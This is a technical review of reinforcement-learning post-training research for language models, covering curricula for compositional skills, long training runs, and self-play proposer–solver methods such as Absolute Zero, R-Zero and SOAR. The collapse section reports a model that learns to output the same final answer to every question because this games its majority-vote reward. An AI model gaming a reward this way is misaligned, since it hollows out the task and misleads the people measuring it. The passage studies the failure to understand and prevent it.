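*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results closer to those from the string functions. The tasks involve changing data structures, for example by inserting or deleting numbers in a list. The researchers compared RL on single operations with RL on sequences of operations, using instruction-tuned models from three families. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences, whereas training on sequences generally improved performance on both.

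The difference was largest in a task that required following several branches and then merging their results. The models could already do the single steps almost perfectly, but when they had practised only those steps, their accuracy on the full task fell quickly to near zero as the problems grew longer. Wang and colleagues' models, in contrast, started with a very low reward on single operations and had much more to gain from practising them. Practising the parts seems to help when the model does them unreliably, but not when it has trouble coordinating them.

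The comparison isn't quite even, because He and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training steps, and a problem with ten operations provides more practice per step than a problem with one. Still, their results suggest stepping stones should include simple combinations of skills as well as separate skills.

Supervised training may have to include simple combinations of skills before RL can teach a model longer ones. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. They then ran RL on problems with three to five linked parts, where the answer to one part is used in the next. RL brought substantial gains when the supervised training had included two-part problems, but none when it hadn't, even though the model had learned to solve each kind of part.

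Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this is in tension with the string experiment. The size of the jump in difficulty may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, some of which their model could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had to go from single problems to chains of at least three parts, with only eight attempts per problem, so it may rarely or never have produced a correct solution to learn from. It was also much smaller and was trained with RL on about 1,000 problems, compared with 50,000 in the string experiment.

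The same arithmetic task shows how much RL can depend on the methods a model already knows. Some problems require the model to find an unknown starting number from the result, which is easiest to do by working backwards. A model taught only to work forwards did not learn to work backwards during RL, and its score on long problems of this kind barely changed, from 10.7% to 11.0%. A model taught both methods improved from 27.1% to 94.1%, largely because it learned which method suited which problem.

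Problems can also be too easy to help a model learn harder ones. A model taught only to work backwards already solved nearly all problems of this kind with two to five steps. Further RL on short problems lowered its accuracy on problems with six to nine steps from 38.9% to 25.6%, whereas RL on the longer problems raised it to 96.0%.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found a stricter limit. Its models see examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation and have to write a program that performs it, choosing from 119 basic operations. When the supervised training included only one-operation programs, GRPO produced no solutions to two-operation problems. When it also included two-operation examples, GRPO raised pass@64 by 2.1 points, but the gain disappeared at 256 attempts and above. Results on problems with three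 or four operations stayed flat.

This is the opposite of the growing lead on nested string functions. One likely reason is that each string problem lists the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out. Ma and Anand's models have to find the operations themselves, which is closer to what makes hard mathematics problems difficult.

Their experiments also show that a generator can easily produce problems that only appear to require a combination of operations. For example, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically gives the same result as a single half-turn. They compared two sets of training examples for an 8-billion-parameter model, choosing the grids in both sets to rule out shortcuts as far as possible. The model reached a pass@64 of 18.3% on two-operation problems after training on examples that needed two operations, but only 0.6% after training on examples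 that a single operation could solve.

### Combined problems in mathematics

Results in mathematics also depend on the kind of combination. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. RL on pairs of problems gave higher accuracy on chains of three than RL on the original problems.

| Model size | RL on original problems | RL on joined pairs |
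|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they measure reliability rather than coverage. The joins are also artificial, because the model is told where to use each answer and doesn't have to work out that two ideas need to be combined.

*OMEGA* (2025) is a harder test because its problems require a model to combine two mathematical skills in one solution. After RL on each skill separately, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on the individual skills but failed to combine them in almost all cases. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. RL can therefore improve a model's ability to carry a result from one known problem to another without teaching it to find a solution that needs both skills at once.

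### Programs that the starting model never writes

The clearest result on problems that a model always fails comes from programming. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) adapts Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build a machine that sorts robots by their coloured tapes. The paper replaces the game's drawings with a new programming language that has only two main kinds of instruction. One removes a colour from the front of the tape, and that colour determines the next step. The other adds a colour to the end. A typical problem asks for a program that accepts every tape containing a particular pattern of colours.

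Their main experiment used a family of these pattern problems, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had a pass@128 of zero, so it failed all 12,800 attempts at the test problems. This puts its average success rate below about 0.023% with 95% confidence.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected when every attempt gets the same reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. A program that passed six tests out of ten received 0.6, so the attempts in a group could get different rewards even when none was fully correct. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps. By then, it had trained the model to occasionally write programs that passed every test, though fewer than one in 10,000 did.

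They then switched to the usual reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. Accuracy then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, training on 48 problems per step with 16 attempts at each would produce a correct program only about once every 13 steps, which helps explain the delay before accuracy rose.

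Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for learning that shows little progress for a long time and then jumps. Such a jump can happen without a sudden discovery by the model. If each success makes later successes more likely, the success rate can grow steadily while remaining too low to notice. Going from 0.01% to 1% takes nearly seven doublings, as does going from 1% to 100%.

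The experiment supports two of the claims called "beyond sharpening". Pass@128 rose from zero to 100%, and problems on which direct RL had stalled became trainable. But these gains came from a more informative reward that gave partial credit, not from extra problems. Partial credit is easy to give for programs with many tests, but a mathematics problem with one numerical answer allows it only if someone also grades the steps.

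In another experiment on the same pattern problems, Sun and colleagues tested whether intermediate problems would help. They trained the model first on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target family. Practice on an intermediate family that also involved matching patterns led to near-complete success on the target. The other family involved reading colours as binary digits and checking whether the resulting number was large enough. It was about as difficult, but performance on the target stayed low after practice on it. The intermediate problems had to require a similar kind of reasoning to the target, as suitable difficulty alone was not enough.

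The method also failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, where the partial reward rose slightly and then stopped, and no program ever passed every test. Sun and colleagues tried to make the jump happen sooner on the original family. Reusing earlier correct solutions did this but slowed the final improvement, and adding feedback from failed tests made training less stable.

To study transfer, they trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training set had 6,000 basic problems from six families, with features such as rotating containers, gravity or several balls. The table gives the share of programs that passed every test after RL.

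| Test problems | Fully correct after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic problems like those in training | 70–85% |
| Easy variations beyond the training range | 50–75% |
| Medium variations | 15–50% |
| Hard variations | below 10% |
| New combinations of familiar features | 60–70% |
| Motions that need a different kind of solution | near zero |

The model had almost never solved the new combinations before RL. Sun and colleagues suggest that such combinations are easier in code, because a programmer can often merge the code for rotation with the code for gravity. Mathematical techniques can be harder to combine. The model's failure on different kinds of motion is more relevant to problems that need a new idea. For example, practice on ordinary bounces didn't help it with starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

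### A long run on mixed tasks

ProRL tested whether longer training on a wide range of tasks could also produce new solutions. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate problems and check the answers.

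A run of this length has trouble with the penalty for drifting from a reference model. As the trained model moves away from the reference, the penalty increasingly opposes further change. Liu and colleagues kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained model. The ideal reweighting formula shows what this does. If each phase reaches its optimum and becomes the reference for the next, then after $m$ phases

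$$\pi_m(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{m\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The result is the same as a single phase with the penalty divided by $m$. Resets let the model move much further from its starting point while still limiting how far it moves in any one phase.

Single-attempt accuracy on logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points. On some puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many times Liu and colleagues sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. Sun and colleagues describe puzzles drawn with letters on a two-dimensional grid as the specific case in which ProRL extended the model's abilities. The starting model probably had little experience with such puzzles, so it had much to learn from RL. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning the expected answer format.

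In mathematics, accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 15 points, but the evidence that coverage grew is much weaker. Liu and colleagues found that pass@k at large k stayed level or fell on some benchmarks, mainly mathematical ones where the starting model already did well, while on some coding tasks it kept rising with further training. Wu and colleagues' later comparison is consistent with this, since few of the problems that became solvable after ProRL were in mathematics.

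ProRL is evidence that coverage rose on some generated puzzles, but not that it rose generally on hard mathematics. The run changed the length of training, the mix of tasks and the handling of the reference model all at once, so its results can't show how much the puzzles contributed or whether practice on them helped with anything else.

### Keeping problems at a useful difficulty

A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as a model improves. If the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 95%, only about a third of groups are mixed, and at 99% only about 8% are. A program that generates problems can produce harder ones as the success rate rises.

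*Frontier Learning* turns this into a training method by searching over a problem generator's settings during RL, which might include the number of steps or the size of a puzzle. A measure of regret guides the search towards settings near the limit of the model's current ability. In general, regret is the gap between the reward a learner gets and the best it could have got. Across several reasoning tasks, the method produced larger relative gains than training on a fixed pool of problems. This comparison supports generating problems during training, but it doesn't show whether the model's coverage rose above the base model's.

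*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* explains why training on problems of varied difficulty can work even if nobody chooses their order. In the problems it analyzes, a model applies a sequence of operations to a starting state. The model can already perform each operation, but it has to learn which one in the prompt comes next. RL that rewards only the final answer provably learns short sequences, but beyond a critical length, the signal at the start of training is exponentially weak. Supervised training can learn these longer sequences because it gives feedback on every step.

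A simplified calculation shows how short problems help. If each of $L$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the overall success rate is $p^L$, and a small increase in $p$ raises it by $Lp^{L-1}$ times that increase. The table lists this multiplier, which indicates how strongly better steps increase the expected final reward.

| Steps in the problem | $p=0.50$ | $p=0.80$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
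| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 7.4 |
| 64 | effectively 0 | 0.00005 | 2.5 |

At first, only the four-step problems provide a useful signal. Once practice on them raises the reliability of each step to 0.80, the 16-step problems become learnable, and practice on those can raise reliability far enough for the 64-step problems to help. Without 16-step problems in the training set, the model would have to keep improving on four-step problems for much longer before it could learn from the 64-step ones, even though it already solved many of the four-step problems. In the theory, the ratio between neighbouring lengths determines whether progress is steady or comes in sudden jumps.

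RL on multiplication problems showed the same pattern. When the training set included a smooth range of number lengths, the model learned the shorter multiplications first, then the longer ones. When it included only a few widely separated lengths, the model made no progress on the harder problems for long periods, and it never improved on some of them.

The theory assumes that easy and hard problems require the same missing skill, so it describes longer multiplications or deeper string functions well. It is less informative about a target that needs a different idea. In Manufactoria, two intermediate families had similar difficulty, but only one helped with the target. A generator that adjusted only difficulty would have had no basis for selecting the helpful family.

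## Self-play that rewards problems for their difficulty

People wrote the generators behind most of these puzzles and programs and decided which skills the problems would exercise. In self-play, language models take over both jobs. A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts each one several times, and RL trains them both. The solver earns a reward for right answers. The proposer earns a learnability reward, which is highest for problems the solver gets right only some of the time. In the simplest version, the proposer gets no target problems, so the solver's success rate is its main guide to what to write.

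### Why middling difficulty

Suppose the solver gets a problem right with probability $p$, and its reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since $r^2=r$, the variance of the reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[r]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p).$$

This is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$, where every attempt earns the same reward, and it peaks at 1/4 when $p=1/2$.

Foster and colleagues call this variance learnability and connect it to how much one training step can achieve. If $J$ is the expected reward on a problem, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ raises it by about $\eta\|\nabla J\|^2$. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the average of $(r-p)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

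$$\|\nabla J\|^2\le p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2.$$

If the last factor stays the same, a problem that the solver gets right 1% of the time has a ceiling about 25 times lower than one it gets right half the time. This is only an upper limit, so a problem with a high ceiling can still teach the solver nothing. Guessing a coin flip, for example, has the highest possible learnability.

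Foster and colleagues note that GRPO removes the factor $p(1-p)$ by dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO still favors problems of medium difficulty, because more of their groups contain both right and wrong answers.

Foster and colleagues' method, LILO, applies this rule to existing problems. At each step it samples eight attempts at every problem in a pool four times the size of the training batch, then trains on the quarter with the highest learnability. With PPO on MATH, LILO raised final accuracy from 19.1% to 21.8% and reached the ordinary run's best score in 2.5 times fewer steps. The extra sampling made each step about 27% longer, so LILO reached that score about twice as fast. With GRPO on a set of 57,000 problems, it raised accuracy from 35.5% to 37.1%. Foster and colleagues also found that learnable problems became harder to find as the model improved, which is a reason to have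 a proposer write new ones.

The rule favours training problems that the solver can already solve. A solver that gets a problem right half the time would solve it at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Training therefore moves the solver beyond sharpening only if practice on these problems transfers to harder ones and so increases coverage.

### Absolute Zero and tasks that Python can check

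A proposer's problems need reliable answers, which *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets by running code. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, one of which is hidden from the solver. For example, a program might reverse a list and then drop the first element, turning [3, 1, 2] into [1, 3].

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
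- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. Any list of three that starts with 3, 1 would do here.
- In induction, it sees some input–output pairs and a short description and writes the program, which Python then tests on pairs it hasn't seen.

One model acts as both proposer and solver. For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output, so the proposer doesn't have to know the answer to its own problem. Python rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results on two runs. The system starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The proposer's prompt includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

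If the solver succeeds on a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This reward favours harder problems than the variance rule does. With $n$ attempts at a problem with true success rate $p$, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. For eight attempts, it peaks at about 0.65 when $p$ is 0.26, compared with 0.50 when $p$ is 0.5. At a success rate of 1% it is 0.07, because the solver usually fails all eight times and the proposer gets no reward.

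The table gives average accuracy on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The two runs on human-written problems started from the same Qwen2.5-7B base model as the first Absolute Zero run.

| Model | RL problems | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| With Absolute Zero | self-written code tasks | 55.2 | 38.4 |
| With SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 human-written | 54.0 | 38.5 |
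| With Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 human-written | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| With Absolute Zero | self-written code tasks | 61.6 | 39.1 |

Practice on code tasks raised mathematics scores about as much as RL on 8,500 mathematics problems. The training did transfer between subjects, but it may have transferred a habit of careful reasoning that the base model seldom used. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B already scores 37.0% on the same mathematics benchmarks. All the scores come from one greedy answer per problem, so they don't measure coverage. On AIME 2024, the coder model went from solving 2 of the 30 problems to solving 6.

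The difficulty reward contributed only a small part of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer to write tasks but didn't train it, the 7B base model still reached 36.0% in mathematics, a gain almost four fifths as large as with the full method. The score was lower when they left earlier tasks out of the proposer's prompt (33.1%) or trained on deduction alone (32.0%), so the variety of the tasks apparently mattered more than how well their difficulty was chosen.

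*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested the reward more directly by replacing it with one that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Validation accuracy fell by 2%. The original proposer wrote harder tasks as training went on, so the reward seems to have changed the difficulty of the tasks more than it changed what the solver learned from them.

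### R-Zero and majority votes

Running a program can't check the answers to most mathematics questions written in ordinary language, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from the solver's own answers. The proposer and solver are separate models that start from the same base. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The share of answers that match it, $\hat p$, serves as a proxy for the success rate. The proposer's reward is $1-2|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

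After five training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these with GRPO for 15 steps, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the vote, and then the next round begins.

Huang and colleagues justify aiming at one half by considering how far the solver is from the ideal solver under a KL-penalised objective. They give $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$ as a lower limit on that distance. If the current solver is the reference model, however, the reweighting formula gives the distance exactly:

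$$\log\!\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and $p=0.5$ the distance is 4.3, well below the supposed lower limit of 12.5. At $p=0.1$ it is 6.7, so the solver is further from the ideal on the harder problem. The variance approximates the distance only when $\beta$ is large. Problems of middling difficulty may give the clearest signal for the next step, but they don't necessarily offer the most to learn.

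The table gives the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks after each round, and the share of the 4B model's labels that Gemini marked correct in a check of 500 questions.

| | Base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
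| Correct labels, 4B (%) | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first 15 solver steps, and every model later declined. GPT-4o separately checked 200 questions per round and judged more of the labels correct, but label accuracy still fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. As the questions got harder, the solver's most common answer was more often wrong.

Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. The 4B model was still improving when about half its labels were wrong, while the 0.6B model began to decline after a round in which 70.6% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety when they train only on their own output. Using separate models for the two roles helped. A single model playing both roles peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, and its labels were less accurate throughout.

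Training the proposer helped more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero, at least for the smaller model. With questions from an untrained proposer, the 4B solver achieved about a third of the full gain and the 8B solver about two thirds. Running R-Zero before ordinary RL on human-labelled problems also raised the 4B model's average score by 2.35 points compared with RL on those problems alone.

### Collapse under self-assigned rewards

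In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of voting by keeping human-written problems and replacing only the answers with majority votes over 32 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained the model on MATH or older AIME problems, its accuracy on other competitions peaked at about the level it reached with the true answers. When they trained it on the harder DAPO set, accuracy peaked at about 75% of that level after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed.

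After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Its reward had risen sharply, because identical answers always agree with each other. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training. But stopping early also rules out further improvement. *Co-rewarding* tries to prevent the collapse by comparing answers to differently worded versions of a question, or by taking the labels from a slowly updated copy of the model.

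R-Zero has some protection against this failure. Its proposer earns no reward for a question on which all ten answers agree, and the filter removes such questions from the solver's training. This may be why R-Zero declined by a few points instead of collapsing.

A more basic limit of majority voting is that it can reward wrong answers on hard problems. Suppose a solver gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. The vote will usually pick the wrong answer, and training will make the right one rarer. On a problem that the solver almost never gets right, the vote is almost always wrong. Training on majority votes is sharpening in the strict sense of Huang, Block and colleagues, because the model's own outputs supply the score. Absolute Zero differs because it checks answers with Python, which can mark the solver's most common answer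 as wrong.

### Repairs in 2026

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) traced R-Zero's decline to repeated problems. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. Over successive rounds, the penalty fell while the questions became more like those of earlier rounds and more alike in the reasoning they required. For example, a question about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles can share few words but need the same pair of equations.

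R-Diverse has a code model translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and measures how similar the programs are. The proposer loses reward when a question is too similar to others in the batch or to questions from any earlier round. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set, so the solver keeps training on earlier skills. The table compares results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The AIME columns give average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

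| Training | Mathematics average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.58 | 10.94 | 6.15 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.07 | 12.71 | 4.27 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.68 | 16.35 | 6.25 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.59 | 19.17 | 11.04 |

R-Diverse kept improving past the point where R-Zero declined, and its largest relative gains were on AIME. In these figures, R-Zero's average AIME score over the two years was 8.5% both before and after training, and all of its improvement came from easier benchmarks. Huang and colleagues, however, report that R-Zero gained about three points on AIME, which accounts for their higher overall average of 49.93. The 8B model also improved, from 49.18 to 56.46 with R-Diverse and to 54.69 with R-Zero.

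*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to guide the proposer with a few human-written examples. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses documents from a pretraining corpus and also changes the reward. Its proposer writes complete interactive environments in Python, which can take many turns to solve, and a hint for each. The proposer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it. This is zero for trivial environments, where the solver doesn't need the hint, and for impossible ones, where the hint doesn't help.

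This reward can also favour problems that a learnability reward would reject. If the solver never succeeds alone but succeeds half the time with the hint, a learnability reward based on the unaided attempts is zero, while SPADE's is 0.5. The solver still can't learn directly from the unaided attempts. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE's average score across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning was 5.3 points higher than that of the best method with a fixed set of environments. Adapting the environments was therefore useful at a larger scale than R-Zero's, but a higher average score doesn't show that coverage rose.

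In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) train a model without a right-or-wrong reward. The model writes questions with worked answers and discards those it always solves. It then learns, seeing only the question, to match the token probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself that also sees the worked answer. This raised a small Gemma 4 model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 10.2 points. Sick and colleagues describe the improvement as amplifying abilities the model already had.

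### Coverage on hard mathematics

Chae and colleagues measured pass@k for Absolute Zero's 3B and 7B coder models on two coding benchmarks and AIME. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many, as in most comparisons of ordinary RL. The difference at large k wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may not have reduced coverage, but there was no sign that it had increased it. The models' outputs became less varied during training, though this happened more slowly when the proposer stayed fixed.

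Chae and colleagues also extend the reweighting argument to Absolute Zero. They argue that when solutions have a very small but positive probability, one step can multiply their total probability by at most a constant factor. This growth can compound, so if the factor were 1.1, a hundred steps could multiply the probability by almost 14,000. The evidence that self-play stayed within the base model's coverage therefore comes more from their measurements than from this argument.

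R-Diverse's gain on AIME, from 8.5% to 15.1%, looks more promising, but it is well within what its base model could reach by repeated sampling. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, RL on human-written problems gave the same base model a larger gain on AIME without raising its coverage. R-Diverse's gain could also have come without an increase in coverage.

These runs have therefore raised pass@1 on hard mathematics, but none has been shown to raise coverage. Whether R-Zero and R-Diverse do so is still unknown. Both evaluations took 32 samples per AIME problem and reported only the average, although the same samples would also give pass@32. Even if pass@32 improved, the choice of problems would still be left largely to chance, because a learnability reward gives the same reward for any problem solved half the time, whether or not it leads towards harder mathematics. Sundaram and colleagues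 address this by rewarding the proposer for measured progress on problems that the solver cannot yet solve.

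## Practice problems rewarded for progress on unsolved ones (SOAR)

SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL; Sundaram et al., ICML 2026 spotlight) rewards the proposer only if practice on its questions makes the solver better at a fixed set of hard, human-written problems, regardless of how difficult the solver finds the questions. The solver had failed each of the hard problems 128 times in a row, and direct RL on them achieved little. SOAR tests the idea of stepping stones more directly than Absolute Zero or R-Zero did, because it compares practice on synthetic questions with training on the hard problems alone.

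### How a set of questions earns its reward

Let $\pi_\phi$ be the proposer, $\pi_\theta$ the solver, $D$ the hard problems set aside for training, and $X$ a set of questions with answers that the proposer writes. The objective is

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(\pi_{\theta'(X)},D)\big],\qquad \theta'(X)=\text{RL-update}(\theta,X),$$

where $R$ is the solver's performance on $D$ after it has trained on $X$. The objective has two levels, because the value of a question set depends on the outcome of another training run. An exact gradient would have to trace the effect of each question through every solver update, which is too expensive. Sundaram and colleagues simply run the solver's training, measure the result and give the proposer that number as an ordinary RL reward.

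The proposer and solver, which the paper calls teacher and student, both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, which SOAR divides into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each set for ten updates, with eight questions per update and 32 rollouts per question.
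3. All 16 copies answer the same 64 problems, drawn at random from $D$, always taking the most likely next token.
4. The reward for a set is the average gain in accuracy of its four copies over the solver they started from.
5. The proposer's update makes the questions in better sets more likely, and the solver goes back to where it was.

Both levels use RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With $g$ rewards in a group, the advantage of item $k$ is its reward minus the average of the others:

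$$A_k=R_k-\frac{1}{g-1}\sum_{j\ne k}R_j.$$

Suppose the four sets raise the solver's accuracy by 2, 0, 0 and 1 percentage points. Their advantages are 1.67, −1, −1 and 0.33. Every question in a set gets the same advantage, so training makes the useless questions in a good set more likely along with the useful ones.

The proposer often writes output that SOAR can't parse into a question and an answer. SOAR discards this output and samples again, and the update needs no correction for the resampling. If $S$ is the set of acceptable outputs, resampling changes the log-probability of each one from $\ln\pi_\phi(z)$ to $\ln\pi_\phi(z)-\ln\pi_\phi(S)$. The extra term is the same for every output, so it cancels in the update because the advantages add up to zero.

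If the solver always went back to the same starting point, the proposer would only learn to help a solver at that level. SOAR therefore changes the starting point when the moving average of the rewards over three cycles exceeds 1 percentage point. A solver trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and SOAR saves that set's questions. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion. Three cycles contain 3,072 answers, so a promotion requires a net gain of about 31 correct ones. Since all 16 copies in a cycle face the same problems, two newly solved problems could be enough.

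In one run on competition problems, rewards fluctuated at first, then rose between cycles 18 and 27 and triggered a promotion. They then fell because the old questions helped the improved solver less, before rising again and triggering a second promotion between cycles 80 and 86.

The proposer never sees the hard problems. Its prompt lists mathematical subjects and the required format, and the reward is its only source of information about those problems. In early experiments, Sundaram and colleagues put sample questions in the prompt, but the proposer often copied them.

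### Results on problems failed 128 times

Sundaram and colleagues took hard problems from MATH and from two collections of competition problems, HARP and OlympiadBench. They sampled 128 solutions to each problem at temperature 1.0, with up to 1,024 tokens per solution, and kept the problems for which none was correct. This left 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH, 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP and 316 of 674 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each set for training and half for testing. They took the MATH problems from the official test set because the starting model scored 60% on the official training problems and only 37% on the test problems, which suggests it had partly memorised the training set.

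SOAR ran on MATH and HARP for up to 200 cycles. Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh solvers on the saved synthetic questions and the hard training problems. On MATH, the solvers trained on the synthetic questions for 64 updates before moving to the hard problems. On the other two benchmarks, they trained on a mixture of both throughout, because starting with easier questions had made performance peak early and then crash.

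The table gives pass@32 in percent on the hard test problems, with the standard deviation across runs. Where OlympiadBench has two figures, the first is for questions SOAR optimised for MATH and the second is for questions it optimised for HARP.

| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
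| Hard problems only, four times the rollouts | 12.4 ± 7.4 | – | – |
| Hard problems and saved SOAR questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 10.6 ± 2.7; 12.0 ± 3.0 |
| Hard problems and new questions from the SOAR proposer | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0; 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| SOAR questions only (the promoted solver) | 18.1 ± 2.4 | 11.8 ± 1.2 | 9.9 ± 2.2; 11.7 ± 1.6 |
| Hard problems and questions from a learnability proposer | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
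| Hard problems and 128 real HARP questions | 23.0 ± 3.9 | 8.7 ± 1.1 | 10.6 ± 1.7 |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH questions | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |
| Hard problems and the full MATH training set | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 | 13.1 ± 0.9 |

Direct training on the hard MATH problems barely improved on the starting model. Adding the saved questions raised pass@32 by another 9.3 points, or about 33 of the 360 test problems. On HARP, the gain was 4.2 points, or about 30 of 714 problems. The solver still rarely succeeded on a single attempt, with its success rate on MATH rising from 0.5% after direct training to 1.7%.

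The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used in the proposer's reward. The gain over direct training was 3.7 points with the questions optimised for MATH and 5.1 points with those optimised for HARP, or only about six and eight problems out of 158.

On MATH, the saved synthetic questions achieved 75% of the gain from adding the full training set of 6,750 real questions, while 128 randomly chosen real questions did as well as the full set. On HARP, the saved questions beat 128 real HARP questions and roughly matched 128 real MATH questions, but the full MATH set gave about twice the gain. Part of that difference may be explained by the solver's training mixture on HARP, where the full MATH set made up 90% of the questions but a set of 128 easier questions made up only 15%.

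### Spread between runs and the cost of the search

The gain on MATH is large compared with the variation between runs. With six runs of each kind, the standard error of the 9.3-point difference would be about 2.4 points if the runs were fully independent, but they used only two sets of saved questions with three solvers each. The saved questions also came from SOAR runs that had reached several promotions, which favours successful runs. New questions from the trained proposers give a fairer figure because they cover all four SOAR runs on MATH. That figure is 19.1%, so selection doesn't explain the gain.

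The comparison with extra computation is weaker. Direct training with 128 rollouts per problem instead of 32 added only 2.8 points, but results varied so much that some runs probably did far better than average. If there were six runs of each kind, the remaining 6.5-point difference would be less than twice its standard error.

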